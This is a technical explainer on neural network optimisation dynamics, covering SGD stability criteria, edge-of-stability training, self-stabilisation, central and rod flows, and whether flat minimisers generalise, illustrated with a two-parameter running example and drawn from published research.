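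We can build this case into the running example. Give the network xy two training examples with inputs 0.603 and 1.279, and set each target equal to its input. The squared inputs are 4/11 and 18/11, which average 1, so the full loss is still ½(1 − xy)² and Γ is still the hyperbola. A step on the example with input c multiplies the gap 1 − xy by about 1 − ηc²(x² + y²). With η = ½, at the point (1.84, 0.54), where x² + y² is 3.67, the two multipliers are ⅓ and −2. (Both examples impose the same constraint, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but with one normal direction the law of large numbers gives Λ directly.)

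In the linear approximation, the median gap after 100 steps is more than 10⁸ times smaller than at the start, and only about 1% of runs have a larger gap than they started with. But the average squared gap is about 10³¹ times larger, almost entirely because of extremely rare runs that draw the larger input nearly every time.

The three criteria select different parts of the hyperbola at η = ½:

| Algorithm and criterion | Stable where the sharpness x² + y² is |
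|---|---|
| Gradient descent | below 4 |
| SGD, mean-square | at most 2.85 |
| SGD, Lyapunov exponent | below 6.72 |

By the Lyapunov criterion, SGD can converge even near (2.5, 0.4), where gradient descent cannot. The multipliers there are −0.17 and −4.24, so the sixfold reduction on one example outweighs the fourfold growth on the other.

### Which criterion matters in practice?

The Lyapunov exponent determines exactly whether SGD can converge near a point. But the run may have to start much closer to that point than training ever gets by chance.

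At (1.84, 0.54) we can estimate how likely a run is to stay near the minimiser, given how close it starts. Each step multiplies the square root of the gap by ½(√2 + √⅓) ≈ 0.996 on average, so the square root is a supermartingale. By the maximal inequality, the probability that the gap ever grows K-fold is at most 1/√K. A run that starts with a gap of 10⁻⁵ therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 0.1, and one that starts with a gap of 0.01 has at most a 32% chance. Mean-square stability rules out points like this one, where rare bursts of growth are large.

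The mean-square criterion is also easier to calculate than a Lyapunov exponent, because the second moments at one step determine those at the next, whereas a Lyapunov exponent depends on a long product of random matrices. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) uses the mean-square criterion partly for this reason.

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derive the exact mean-square threshold for any number of directions and any batch size B. They show that an algorithm that takes a single-example step with probability p and a full-batch step otherwise has the same threshold, where p is about 1/B for a large dataset. Reducing the batch size therefore never makes a minimiser more stable in mean square, though moderate batches behave much like the full batch. If the training set in the last example contained many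 copies of the two examples, batches of ten would raise the limit on the sharpness from 2.85 to 3.84, close to the full-batch value of 4.

The mean-square condition can be much stricter than the gradient descent condition when there are many normal directions. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that the mean-square condition limits the trace of the Hessian, not just the sharpness, to 2/η. At η = 0.01, gradient descent allows a curvature of up to 200 in each of 10,000 normal directions, while SGD with one example per step requires all 10,000 curvatures to add up to at most 200.

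Momentum raises the limit on the curvature for large batches and lowers it for small ones. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), the limit is 2(1 + β)/η for large batches and 2(1 − β)/η when mini-batch noise dominates. With β = 0.9, these are 3.8/η and 0.2/η.

Wu and colleagues tested the mean-square predictions by switching algorithms near a minimiser. Their condition implies that the non-uniformity s should be at most about √B/η. They trained on FashionMNIST using gradient descent with η = 0.1, which ended at a sharpness of 19.7 and s = 45.2. When they continued with η = 0.3 or 0.5, for which the sharpness limit 2/η is 6.7 or 4, gradient descent left the minimiser. SGD with η = 0.1 also left with batches of one or four, for which the limits on s are 10 and 20. On a version of the data with 200 extra randomly labelled images, s was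 51.7, and SGD with batches of 100 stayed, as expected, since the limit was 100.

These results agree with the predictions, but they don't show which criterion is right. With more than one normal direction, Wu and colleagues' condition is sufficient for mean-square stability but not necessary, so a point that violates it may still be stable. Wu and colleagues also did not measure Lyapunov exponents. Chemnitz and Engel leave tracking Λ during the training of a real network as an open problem, since computing it there means multiplying long sequences of very large random matrices.

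## Why do large learning rates not throw the iterates out?

Gradient descent moves away from any point of Γ whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, as the run from (2.5, 0.41) did. Real networks reach this threshold in ordinary training, often long before they fit their data. Gradient descent then becomes unstable but usually does not diverge. The loss keeps falling, unevenly, while the sharpness stays close to 2/η.

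### What happens at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues documented this behaviour in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. In their basic experiment, they trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of width 200 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise, which they called progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, it climbed to the threshold of 200. The iterates then began to swing along the Hessian's top eigenvector, a little further each time. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, but about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed 200, the loss spiked. The loss then resumed its uneven fall, and the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training.

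In another run, they trained with η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and levelled off again at 300. So the learning rate had kept the sharpness from rising past 200, not a lack of sharper regions.

They found the same pattern in eleven small architectures, with squared error and with cross-entropy, and in a transformer trained on the WikiText-2 language data. In a standard VGG image classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228 along the numerically computed gradient flow. Gradient descent would therefore need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay stable throughout, but with η = 0.16 the same network finished training in 329 steps.

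Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, reproduced the pattern in a four-layer network and a small vision transformer trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. They also measured how well JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs, aligns with the training targets. In the four-layer network, this alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step while the sharpness was falling, and hardly changed or fell slightly while the sharpness was rising. The unstable phases therefore seem to change the network's features as well as limit the curvature.

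There are two main exceptions. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, because the loss flattens out once the network's predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. With mini-batch SGD, the sharpness stays lower and need not settle at any fixed value.

### Why the sharpness rises in the first place

The running example, L = ½(1 − xy)², is a simple case of progressive sharpening. On the gradient-flow path from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), the sharpness falls from 0.99 to 0.5, then rises to 2. Fitting the target requires larger weights, and larger weights make the output more sensitive to each of them. If we replace the target 1 by b > 0, gradient flow from the same starting point ends at x = y = √b with sharpness 2b, so a larger target leads to a sharper minimiser.

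*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (Yoo, Song and Yun, 2025) generalises this calculation to deep linear networks with one neuron per layer. It defines the difficulty of a dataset as the squared length of the shortest linear model that fits it, and uses difficulty to bound the sharpness at the end of training. Difficulty grows with the number of examples, which fits the observation that larger training sets produce more sharpening. Deeper networks and larger batches also produce more sharpening. There is still no general explanation of why sharpness rises in deep nonlinear networks, and the theories below mostly assume that it does.

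### The self-stabilisation loop

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the instability does not run away. Let u be the displacement along the steepest direction, measured from a reference point where the sharpness S is exactly 2/η, and let e be the amount by which the current sharpness exceeds 2/η. One step multiplies u by 1 − η(2/η + e), so

u ← −(1 + ηe)u

The displacement changes sign at every step. Its size grows if e is positive and shrinks if e is negative.

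A quadratic approximation of the loss stops here and predicts divergence. The next term in the gradient is ½u²∇S, the same third-derivative term that turns label noise into a drift. Here it pushes the iterate towards lower sharpness. Write α for −∇L·∇S, the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β for ‖∇S‖². Then

e ← e + η(α − ½βu²)

Together the two equations form a loop:

1. While u is small, the sharpness rises steadily and passes 2/η.
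2. The oscillation grows exponentially.
3. Once |u| exceeds √(2α/β), the cubic term outweighs progressive sharpening and the sharpness falls.
4. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

The same equations describe predators and prey, with the oscillation as the predator. If we treat the steps as continuous, the loop conserves the quantity

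z − log z − 1 + e²/α, where z = βu²/(2α)

This limits the swings. Suppose the oscillation is a hundred times smaller than its resting size √(2α/β) when the sharpness crosses 2/η. The oscillation then peaks at about 3.4 times its resting size, and the sharpness moves about 2.9√α either side of the threshold. With η = 0.01 and α = 4, the sharpness ranges from about 194 to 206. Starting from a much smaller oscillation makes the swings only slightly larger, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the starting size.

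The loop involves only two directions, the steepest one and the direction of ∇S, and gradient descent proceeds almost normally in all the others. Damian and colleagues therefore compare gradient descent with a constrained path, which takes ordinary gradient steps but returns after each one to the nearest point with sharpness at most 2/η and no slope along the steepest direction. The loss on this path falls steadily. The actual loss is higher by about u²/η, and this excess produces the spikes.

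The theorem shows that gradient descent follows the constrained path plus the predicted oscillation, up to smaller errors, for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps. A small loop takes about 4.4/(η√α) steps, so the guarantee lasts for a time comparable to one loop, not a whole training run. The proof assumes that α is positive, that only one eigenvalue is near 2/η, and that the third and fourth derivatives are well behaved.

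In experiments, the agreement lasted much longer. The models were a fully connected and a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer trained on movie-review sentences. Gradient descent stayed close to the constrained path throughout, while its distance from the gradient-flow path kept growing. After a few loops, the oscillation settled at its resting size. Some other runs, especially with logistic loss, needed a more general version of the equations because the fourth derivative was too large. The motion looked much more chaotic once several eigenvalues had reached 2/η.

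### A normal form near the flattest minimisers

The loss is constant on Γ itself, so α is zero and nothing raises the sharpness again. The cubic term can then move an unstable run to flatter points until it is stable. MacDonald and Vidal make this precise with a normal form, a choice of coordinates in which the update rule becomes simple.

Let F be the set of flattest points on Γ, where flat refers to the sharpness. Near F, they describe an iterate by its position z on Γ, its displacement v in the steepest normal direction and its displacement w in the other normal directions. Apart from smaller terms, one step of gradient descent is

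z ← z − ζv²∇_Γλ(z)

v ← (1 − ηλ(z))v + v³

w ← (I − ηΛ(z))w

Here λ(z) is the sharpness at z, Λ(z) contains the other normal curvatures, and ζ is positive near F. The first equation is gradient descent on the sharpness along Γ with a step size proportional to v², so the iterates move towards flatter points only while they oscillate. The third equation is a contraction.

The second equation has a flip bifurcation at ηλ = 2. As ηλ passes 2, the multiplier of v passes −1, so v = 0 stops attracting the iterates. Since each step reverses the sign of v, the term v³ opposes the growth in |v|. For ηλ slightly above 2, the growth and the cubic term balance, and v alternates between +√(ηλ − 2) and −√(ηλ − 2).

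The result applies to squared error and needs five assumptions:

- The N equations for an exact fit are independent everywhere on Γ.
- The largest eigenvalue is distinct from the second largest near F, so the sharpness is a smooth function there.
- F is a smooth surface within Γ, and the sharpness rises quadratically in every direction along Γ that leaves F.
- A small displacement from F along the steepest direction stays on the same line under gradient descent.
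- A certain combination of third and fourth derivatives is positive on F, and its first derivative along Γ is zero there. The positive sign is what makes the oscillation limit itself.

The running example meets all five conditions. On the positive branch, F is the single point (1, 1), and gradient descent keeps the line y = x fixed. At a small distance s along the curve from (1, 1), the sharpness is about 2 + 2s². The combination of derivatives equals 8 when η = 1, and its first derivative is zero because swapping x and y doesn't change the loss.

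The lowest sharpness on the curve is 2, so the critical learning rate is 1. MacDonald and Vidal prove that runs starting close enough to F with v ≠ 0 have one outcome for learning rates below 1 and another for learning rates above 1.

| Learning rate | Result near F | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Below critical | After a possible unstable period, exponential convergence to a point of Γ that is usually not the flattest | With η = 0.9, a run from (1.6, 0.6) ends near (1.13, 0.89) |
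| Critical | Convergence to F, with the distance shrinking like 1/√k after k steps | With η = 1, the gap 1 − xy is still about 0.007 in size after 10,000 steps |
| Slightly above critical | Exponential convergence to a two-step cycle across F | With η = 1.1, runs end up alternating between (1.116, 1.116) and (0.815, 0.815) |

In the run with η = 0.9, the curve near the start has a sharpness of about 2.97, above the limit of 2.22. The gap 1 − xy grows from 0.04 to 0.72 in six steps, changing sign at each step. These large gaps quickly shrink the imbalance x² − y² and move the run towards (1, 1). By step 11, the local sharpness is about 2.06 and the gap is shrinking. Movement along Γ then fades before the run reaches the flattest point.

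With η = 1.1 the run never converges to Γ, but it stays within about 0.26 of it forever. The cycle alternates between two points on the line x = y, whose coordinates p and q satisfy pq = 1/η and p² + q² = 1 + 1/η. Every two steps near the cycle multiply a small imbalance x² − y² by 3 − 2η = 0.8, so the imbalance shrinks. Larger learning rates eventually produce longer cycles and chaos, which the theorems do not cover.

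The final sharpness of 2.06 is noticeably below the limit of 2.22, whereas neural networks usually finish training just under the limit. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that such a gap often appears in matrix factorisation and two-layer networks. They construct a simple loss without this gap and prove that gradient descent from starting points in a large region ends with a sharpness close to 2/η.

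### Matrix factorisation, and a repaired proof

An earlier version of the normal form, by MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), covered one constraint and one isolated flattest point. This excludes even a slightly larger version of the running example, in which x and y are vectors with m > 1 entries and the network computes their inner product. The flattest solutions are then those where x = y and x has length 1. They form a sphere of dimension m − 1, so none of them is isolated.

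MacDonald and Vidal prove that their assumptions hold for products of any number of matrices, provided that no layer is narrower than the output, and that the target matrix has full rank and a unique largest singular value. With two 2 × 2 matrices, there are eight parameters, Γ has dimension 4 and F has dimension 2. In simulations with three 2 × 2 matrices, all three kinds of behaviour appeared as predicted.

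They also correct an error in the earlier proof. To simplify the equation for v, that proof used a textbook result for a map of one variable, as if the position z were fixed. But z moves whenever v is non-zero, and the change of coordinates depends on z, so it has to take the right form at both the old and new positions. This leads to a partial differential equation that becomes singular on F, and the fifth assumption ensures that the equation has a sufficiently smooth solution. The solution may not be analytic, so the old convergence proof at the critical learning rate no longer works. MacDonald and Vidal replace it with a more elementary proof based on a quantity that decreases along the run.

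These theorems are local. MacDonald and Vidal do not think these results explain progressive sharpening or the edge of stability, except at the very end of training, when the iterates have reached the flattest part of Γ. Before that, the loss still has a slope that pushes the iterates towards sharper points, and a model of training has to include this slope.

### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues propose such a model in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). The central flow describes the average position of the oscillating iterates, which we write as c. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, and one unit of time per step, it is

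dc/dt = −η(∇L(c) + ½σ²∇S(c))

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and this is ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, σ² takes exactly the value that stops the sharpness from rising:

σ² = −2∇L·∇S/‖∇S‖²

This is 2α/β, the square of the resting size in the self-stabilisation loop. The central flow is therefore gradient flow constrained to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and σ² measures the strength of the correction needed to enforce the constraint. If gradient flow on the loss starts to move the iterates back towards flatter points, σ² drops to zero and they leave the edge of stability.

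When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Three conditions restrict Σ: it has no negative eigenvalues, no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2/η, and oscillation occurs only in directions with curvature exactly 2/η. Requiring these conditions to keep holding as c moves determines Σ at each moment.

In experiments, the central flow accurately predicted long training paths of neural networks. It was less accurate at larger learning rates, generally more accurate for squared error than for cross-entropy, and may fail for ReLU and other activations with corners. Computing it takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks and datasets. The derivation is heuristic, since it averages over the oscillation without specifying over how many steps.

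### A steep valley with a sloping floor

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looks for a limit in which the central flow becomes exact. Letting η shrink does not work, because the threshold 2/η then moves out of reach. Berthier instead keeps η fixed and writes the loss as

L = g + εh

The loss has the form g + εh, where g has a manifold of minimisers and ε is small. The term εh gives the loss a slope of order ε along this manifold, so it is not a manifold of minimisers for the full loss. As ε shrinks, gradient descent with learning rate η should converge to the gradient flow of h along the manifold, constrained to points where the sharpness of g is at most 2/η.

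The slope pushes the iterates along the floor with a force of order ε, while an oscillation of size a pushes them towards flatter points with a force of order a². These forces balance when a is of order √ε, which sets the size of the oscillation. The sharpness then differs from 2/η by order √ε, so each step changes the oscillation by a fraction of order √ε, and a loop takes about 1/√ε steps.

After k steps, the motion thus has three separate clocks: k for the flips from side to side, √ε k for the self-stabilisation loop and εk for travel along the floor. Berthier's smallest example has

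g = ½(y + ζx)x² and h = −x − y

where ζ is a constant. The valley floor is the line x = 0 with y > 0, and the sharpness there is y. The slope moves y upwards until it reaches 2/η. With η = 0.3, the limit is 6.67, and the three timescales are as follows.

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| One oscillation across the valley | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| One small self-stabilisation loop | about 150 steps | about 1,500 steps |
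| Rise in sharpness by 1, below the limit | about 330 steps | about 33,000 steps |
| Resting size of the oscillation | 0.14 | 0.014 |

To derive the flow, Berthier expands the iterates in powers of √ε and treats the three clocks as independent variables. Matching terms of equal size gives one equation for each power. Many of these equations have solutions that grow without limit, so Berthier discards those solutions to keep the corrections small. At order √ε, this leaves an oscillation that changes sign at each step. At order ε, the same procedure gives both the self-stabilisation loop and the central flow, with σ² equal to the average squared oscillation over one loop.

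This derivation is formal, so it does not prove that the expansion converges or bound the error. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The derivation also treats the floor as flat and assumes that the rescaled iterates have a limit and that this limit stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

The last assumption can fail. If we remove −x from h, nothing disturbs the iterates across the valley, and x shrinks towards zero while the sharpness is still rising. With η = 0.3, ε = 0.03 and y starting at 4, x shrinks by a factor of about 10⁷⁷, by a rough calculation, before y reaches the threshold of 6.67. After that, x grows again, but it does not regain its starting size until y is above 10. In Berthier's simulation of this case with ζ = 1, the iterates stayed above the threshold for a long time, and when self-stabilisation began, it was so violent that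 the run diverged. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some steady disturbance across the valley, such as a slope, gradient noise or rounding error.

Yoo and colleagues found a related effect in their one-neuron-per-layer model. The sharpness at which the first rapid drop began depended on the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and higher precision could make the loss blow up. Larger rounding errors can thus start the oscillation early and help keep the iterates near the valley floor.

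The expansion also explains some of the fluctuations around the central flow. In the small example with one eigenvalue at the threshold, the loops slowly shrink if ζ² > 2/9 and grow if ζ² is smaller. Neural networks seem to behave like the first case, but nobody has yet explained why. With two or more eigenvalues at the threshold, the fluctuations generally persist. Holding several eigenvalues there usually requires a covariance matrix Σ of rank two or more. An oscillation along one fixed line has a covariance of rank one, so the direction of the oscillation has to keep changing. Berthier trained a network with two hidden layers on part of CIFAR-10 and saw the fluctuations shrink until a second eigenvalue reached the threshold, then settle at a larger size.

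### Models that keep the oscillation

The central flow averages over whole loops, so it cannot reproduce the first overshoot of the sharpness or the loss spikes that come with it. Two other models average only over pairs of consecutive steps.

In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) picture two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod. The individual iterates jump from side to side, but the rod's midpoint and length change smoothly. The midpoint follows the average of the gradients at the two ends. A matrix records the rod's length and direction but not which end comes first, so it does not flip when the iterates switch sides.

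For a quadratic loss, the rod shrinks if the curvature is below 2/η and grows if it is above. With the loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, where S and Q are positive constants, the curvature decreases with distance from the origin. If S is slightly above 2/η, the rod settles at a half-length of √((S − 2/η)/Q). This matches gradient descent exactly, since a step from that distance lands at the same distance on the other side of the origin.

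Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, objects that Rod Flow fails to capture self-stabilisation when training first reaches the threshold. Edge Flow uses the same equation for the centre of the oscillation but separates its direction from its size. The direction turns towards the steepest eigenvector, and the half-length ℓ obeys

dℓ/dt = (S − 2/η)ℓ

with one step of gradient descent taking η units of time. Nothing in the model imposes a limit on the sharpness. When ℓ grows, the average gradient at the two ends steers the centre towards flatter regions, which brings S back down. The starting value of ℓ is a small positive number that stands for rounding errors and other disturbances. If it were zero, the model would reduce to gradient flow. On a vision transformer trained with part of CIFAR-10, Edge Flow reproduced the loss spikes and the first oscillations of the sharpness.

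| Model | What it tracks | What keeps the sharpness near 2/η | Main work per numerical step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central flow | Position averaged over whole loops | A constraint | Top eigenvectors and a matrix optimisation problem |
| Rod Flow | Midpoint and extent of two consecutive iterates | Feedback from the oscillation | Gradients at both ends and updates to a low-rank matrix |
| Edge Flow | Centre, direction and size of the oscillation | Feedback from the oscillation | Two gradients and one Hessian–vector product |

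Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, later derived both the central flow and Rod Flow from a single function of two points:

A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η)

Elon Litman had introduced this function, the edge coupling, earlier in the year. Setting its derivative with respect to θ to zero gives θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), one step of gradient descent. Setting its derivative with respect to θ′ to zero gives the step from θ′ back to θ. Both derivatives are zero only if θ = θ′ is a stationary point of the loss or the two points form a two-step cycle. The points (1.116, 1.116) and (0.815, 0.815) form such a cycle in the running example with η = 1.1.

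Regis and Chewi get Rod Flow by letting the midpoint descend on this function while the half-difference between the points ascends. This version corrects an error in their original equations, which gave the rod a positive length even on a straight slope, where gradient descent doesn't oscillate. For a quadratic loss, the corrected half-length grows or shrinks in proportion to S − 2/η, as in Edge Flow. They get the central flow by replacing the loss in the edge coupling with its local quadratic approximation and requiring the constraint on the sharpness to persist. The oscillation is then solved for at each moment instead of evolving from its earlier values. In terms of Berthier's clocks, Rod Flow averages over the flips, while the central flow also averages over the loops.

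The same construction gives both kinds of flow for momentum and Adam, with a rescaled sharpness and threshold for Adam. In tests on small networks, these flows followed the actual iterates through the transition to the edge of stability.

Tracking the loops has so far improved accuracy only slightly. Berthier compared the central flow with the original Rod Flow, Edge Flow and a fourth model on the two-parameter valley. The models that track the loops reproduced them, but often with the wrong size or timing.

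## What are the flattest minimisers like, and do they generalise better?

Label noise moves the iterates along Γ towards a smaller Hessian trace, and large learning rates keep them away from points with high sharpness. For most networks, nobody knows what function the flattest points of Γ compute. In the few simple models where we can work it out, the flattest solutions use few inputs or few distinct features. It is much less clear whether flat minimisers generally predict new data better.

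### Sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network computes a linear function of d inputs, with coefficients

wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ²

Here u and v are the trained parameters, so D = 2d. Suppose the targets come from a true coefficient vector w* with only κ non-zero entries, and every input coordinate is +1 or −1. Then the trace of the Hessian on Γ is 4Σ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²).

For a given wⱼ, the sum uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, where it equals |wⱼ|. The lowest possible trace for a given w is therefore 4Σ|wⱼ|. Minimising the trace over Γ means fitting the data with the smallest ℓ1 norm, Σ|wⱼ|, a standard way to find sparse solutions.

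For example, take the three inputs (1, 1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1), each with target 1, and let w* be (1, 0, 0, 0). The coefficients (1 − t, t, t, t) fit the data for every t.

| Coefficients | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares | Lowest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 6 |

The flattest solution is the true one. The solution in the second row has the smallest sum of squares, and gradient descent ends there if all the parameters start at the same large value α. Training from such a large α is called the lazy or kernel regime.

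Label noise changes the outcome because it shrinks the products uⱼvⱼ. Gradient flow keeps each product constant, so training that starts with large products stays in the kernel regime. One step of SGD with label noise multiplies each product by exactly 1 − 4η²r², where r is the current error. Since label noise keeps r away from zero, the products shrink until uⱼ or vⱼ is close to zero for every j, whatever the starting values.

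Li, Wang and Arora prove that label-noise SGD with a small enough constant learning rate η recovers w* to any desired accuracy from on the order of κ ln d examples. The result holds with high probability over the training data, for almost every starting point, after on the order of 1/η² steps. Gradient descent in the kernel regime needs on the order of d examples. With n examples and Gaussian inputs, its expected test loss is at least (1 − n/d)‖w*‖², however long it trains. For d = 10,000 and κ = 50, κ ln d is about 460, while kernel-regime gradient descent with 5,000 examples would still have an expected test loss of at least ‖w*‖²/2.

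Li, Wang and Arora define Γ using only points with no zero coordinates, so that Γ is a smooth manifold on which the Hessian has constant rank. The sparse solution has zero coordinates, so it lies on the boundary of Γ, where the limiting flow is undefined. They prove that the flow still converges to this solution and cannot get stuck at a worse boundary point.

### When Adam's preference helps

In the same network, the minimum of Adam's regulariser Σ√Hᵢᵢ for a given w is 2Σ√|wⱼ|, which favours sparse coefficients more strongly than the ℓ1 norm does. In the small example, the second solution has 1.5 times the trace of the sparse one, but about 2.4 times the value of Adam's regulariser.

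Li, Wen and Lyu compared the two optimisers with d = 10,000 and κ = 50. Adam's final test loss dropped sharply towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the training set grew. They also tried versions of Adam that divide by vᵢ^λ instead of √vᵢ, for which the regulariser is Σ|wⱼ|^(1−λ), up to a constant. The test loss dropped just as sharply even at λ = 0.01, the smallest value they tried. The regulariser is then almost the ℓ1 norm, so the difference in regularisers may not explain the whole gap between Adam and SGD.

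Adam's advantage disappeared in deep matrix factorisation, where a product of two or five matrices has to recover a low-rank matrix from linear measurements. Earlier theory shows that in this setting a small trace of H roughly means a small sum of singular values, which favours low rank. Adam reached a smaller Σ√Hᵢᵢ than SGD but a larger trace, and its test loss was higher despite a similar training loss. Adam's regulariser depends on the choice of coordinate axes, which suits a vector with many zero entries, but a low-rank matrix need not have any zero entries.

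### One feature copied across all neurons

Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, find the flattest points for a class of nonlinear networks. The network has m neurons and computes

f(x) = φ(θ₁·x) + … + φ(θₘ·x)

Training changes the weight vectors θⱼ, while the output weights stay fixed at one. At the minimisers with the smallest trace, every neuron responds identically to each training example:

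θⱼ·xᵢ = φ⁻¹(yᵢ/m) for every neuron j and example i

where yᵢ is the target for input xᵢ. The feature matrix, which lists θⱼ·xᵢ for every neuron and example, therefore has rank one.

This follows from a short calculation. For inputs of length one and a loss equal to the sum of squared errors, the trace on Γ is 2ΣᵢΣⱼ φ′(θⱼ·xᵢ)². With one example, each neuron contributes s = φ(z) to the output, and φ′(z)² as a function of s has second derivative 2φ‴(z)/φ′(z). If φ′ and φ‴ are positive, this function is convex, so the sum over neurons is smallest when they all contribute equally. For example, with φ(z) = z³ + z, two neurons and a target of 2, the trace is about 23 if the neurons contribute equally and 34 if one neuron produces the whole output.

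Label-noise SGD reaches such a point from any start, with high probability and to any desired accuracy, under these conditions:

- The activation has positive first and third derivatives, or is exactly z³. This excludes ReLU and tanh.
- The training inputs are linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input coordinates.
- The activation satisfies βφ″ ≤ (φ′)²φ‴ for some β > 0, which ensures fast convergence along Γ.
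- The learning rate is small enough, and training lasts for a number of steps of order 1/η², up to a logarithmic factor.

When Gatmiry and colleagues used more examples than input coordinates, the neurons gathered into a few clusters instead of one.

This low rank is different from the low rank of the Hessian. Suppose the network has 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 80 training examples, and meets these conditions with φ′ positive. The Hessian then has rank 80 at every point of Γ, flat or sharp. The feature matrix can have rank up to 50 when training first reaches Γ, and its rank falls to one only as the iterates approach the flattest points.

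The flattest network uses a single feature even when the targets depend on several different ones, so the theorem does not show that it generalises. Sparse regression works well because the true coefficients are sparse, so the preference for simple solutions matches the problem.

### The evidence from trained networks

*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains the usual argument that flat minimisers generalise better, which assumes that the test loss is a slightly perturbed copy of the training loss. If the perturbation shifts the minimum by a small vector δ, the test loss at the trained parameters is above its minimum by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. This gap is small when the curvature is low.

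Early experiments seemed to support this. Wen, Ma and Li (2023) recount in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that Keskar and others found larger batches led to both sharper solutions and worse generalisation. They also cite a large 2019 study by Yiding Jiang and others, in which sharpness-based measures correlated most strongly with generalisation.

That study compared more than 40 measures across over 10,000 trained models. According to *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two measures that combined sharpness with the size of the weights had modest correlations with generalisation. They scored 0.360 and 0.398, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the ranking by generalisation and 0 means no relation.

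Later results were weaker. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found a clearly positive correlation in restricted settings, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one combination of data augmentations. The correlation disappeared across all the models together, and it was much lower for vision transformers, even among those trained with the same augmentations.

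Correlations also cannot show that flatness causes better generalisation, because changing the batch size affects much else about training. SGD does not always lead to flatter minimisers either. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model in which SGD minimises fluctuations, and finds that this coincides with minimising sharpness only under special conditions.

### The rescaling objection

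*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised the more basic problem that two minimisers can compute the same function but differ in sharpness. In the running example, rescaling (x, y) to (γx, y/γ) leaves the function unchanged but changes the sharpness from x² + y² to γ²x² + y²/γ². Rescaling (1, 1) with γ = 10 raises the sharpness from 2 to about 100 without changing the test loss. Dinh and colleagues use the same symmetry in ReLU networks to make a minimiser arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions, so high sharpness does not imply poor generalisation.

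The objection is weaker in the other direction, because rescaling can raise the sharpness on the hyperbola without limit but cannot lower it below 2. There may likewise be a limit to how much rescaling can flatten a minimiser that generalises badly.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) prove in *Flatness and Generalization* that such a limit exists in some two-layer networks. The inputs are Gaussian, the number of examples n equals the number of input coordinates, and the targets depend on only a few directions in the input. The activation is homogeneous, so multiplying its input by γ > 0 multiplies its output by γᶜ, with c = 1 for ReLU.

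For ReLU neurons with incoming weights scaled to length one, the lowest trace that rescaling can give a solution is about √d times the sum of the absolute output weights, up to logarithmic factors. A solution that needs large output weights to fit the data therefore stays sharp however we rescale it. In one class of solutions that generalise badly, the neurons point in the wrong directions and the trace is always at least about n^(c/(c+1)) times the minimum. For ReLU with 10,000 examples, this factor is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

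They also prove that every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum will generalise if the targets are a sum of functions of single directions, the network can approximate that sum well, and the noise in the targets is low. This supports the claim that the flattest solutions generalise, but not that a flatter solution is always better.

Even the claim about the flattest solutions fails for some data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, identify three cases for two-layer ReLU networks:

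1. Flatness provably implies generalisation.
2. Some of the flattest networks do not generalise, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail too.
3. Some of the flattest networks do not generalise, but algorithms that minimise sharpness still find ones that do.

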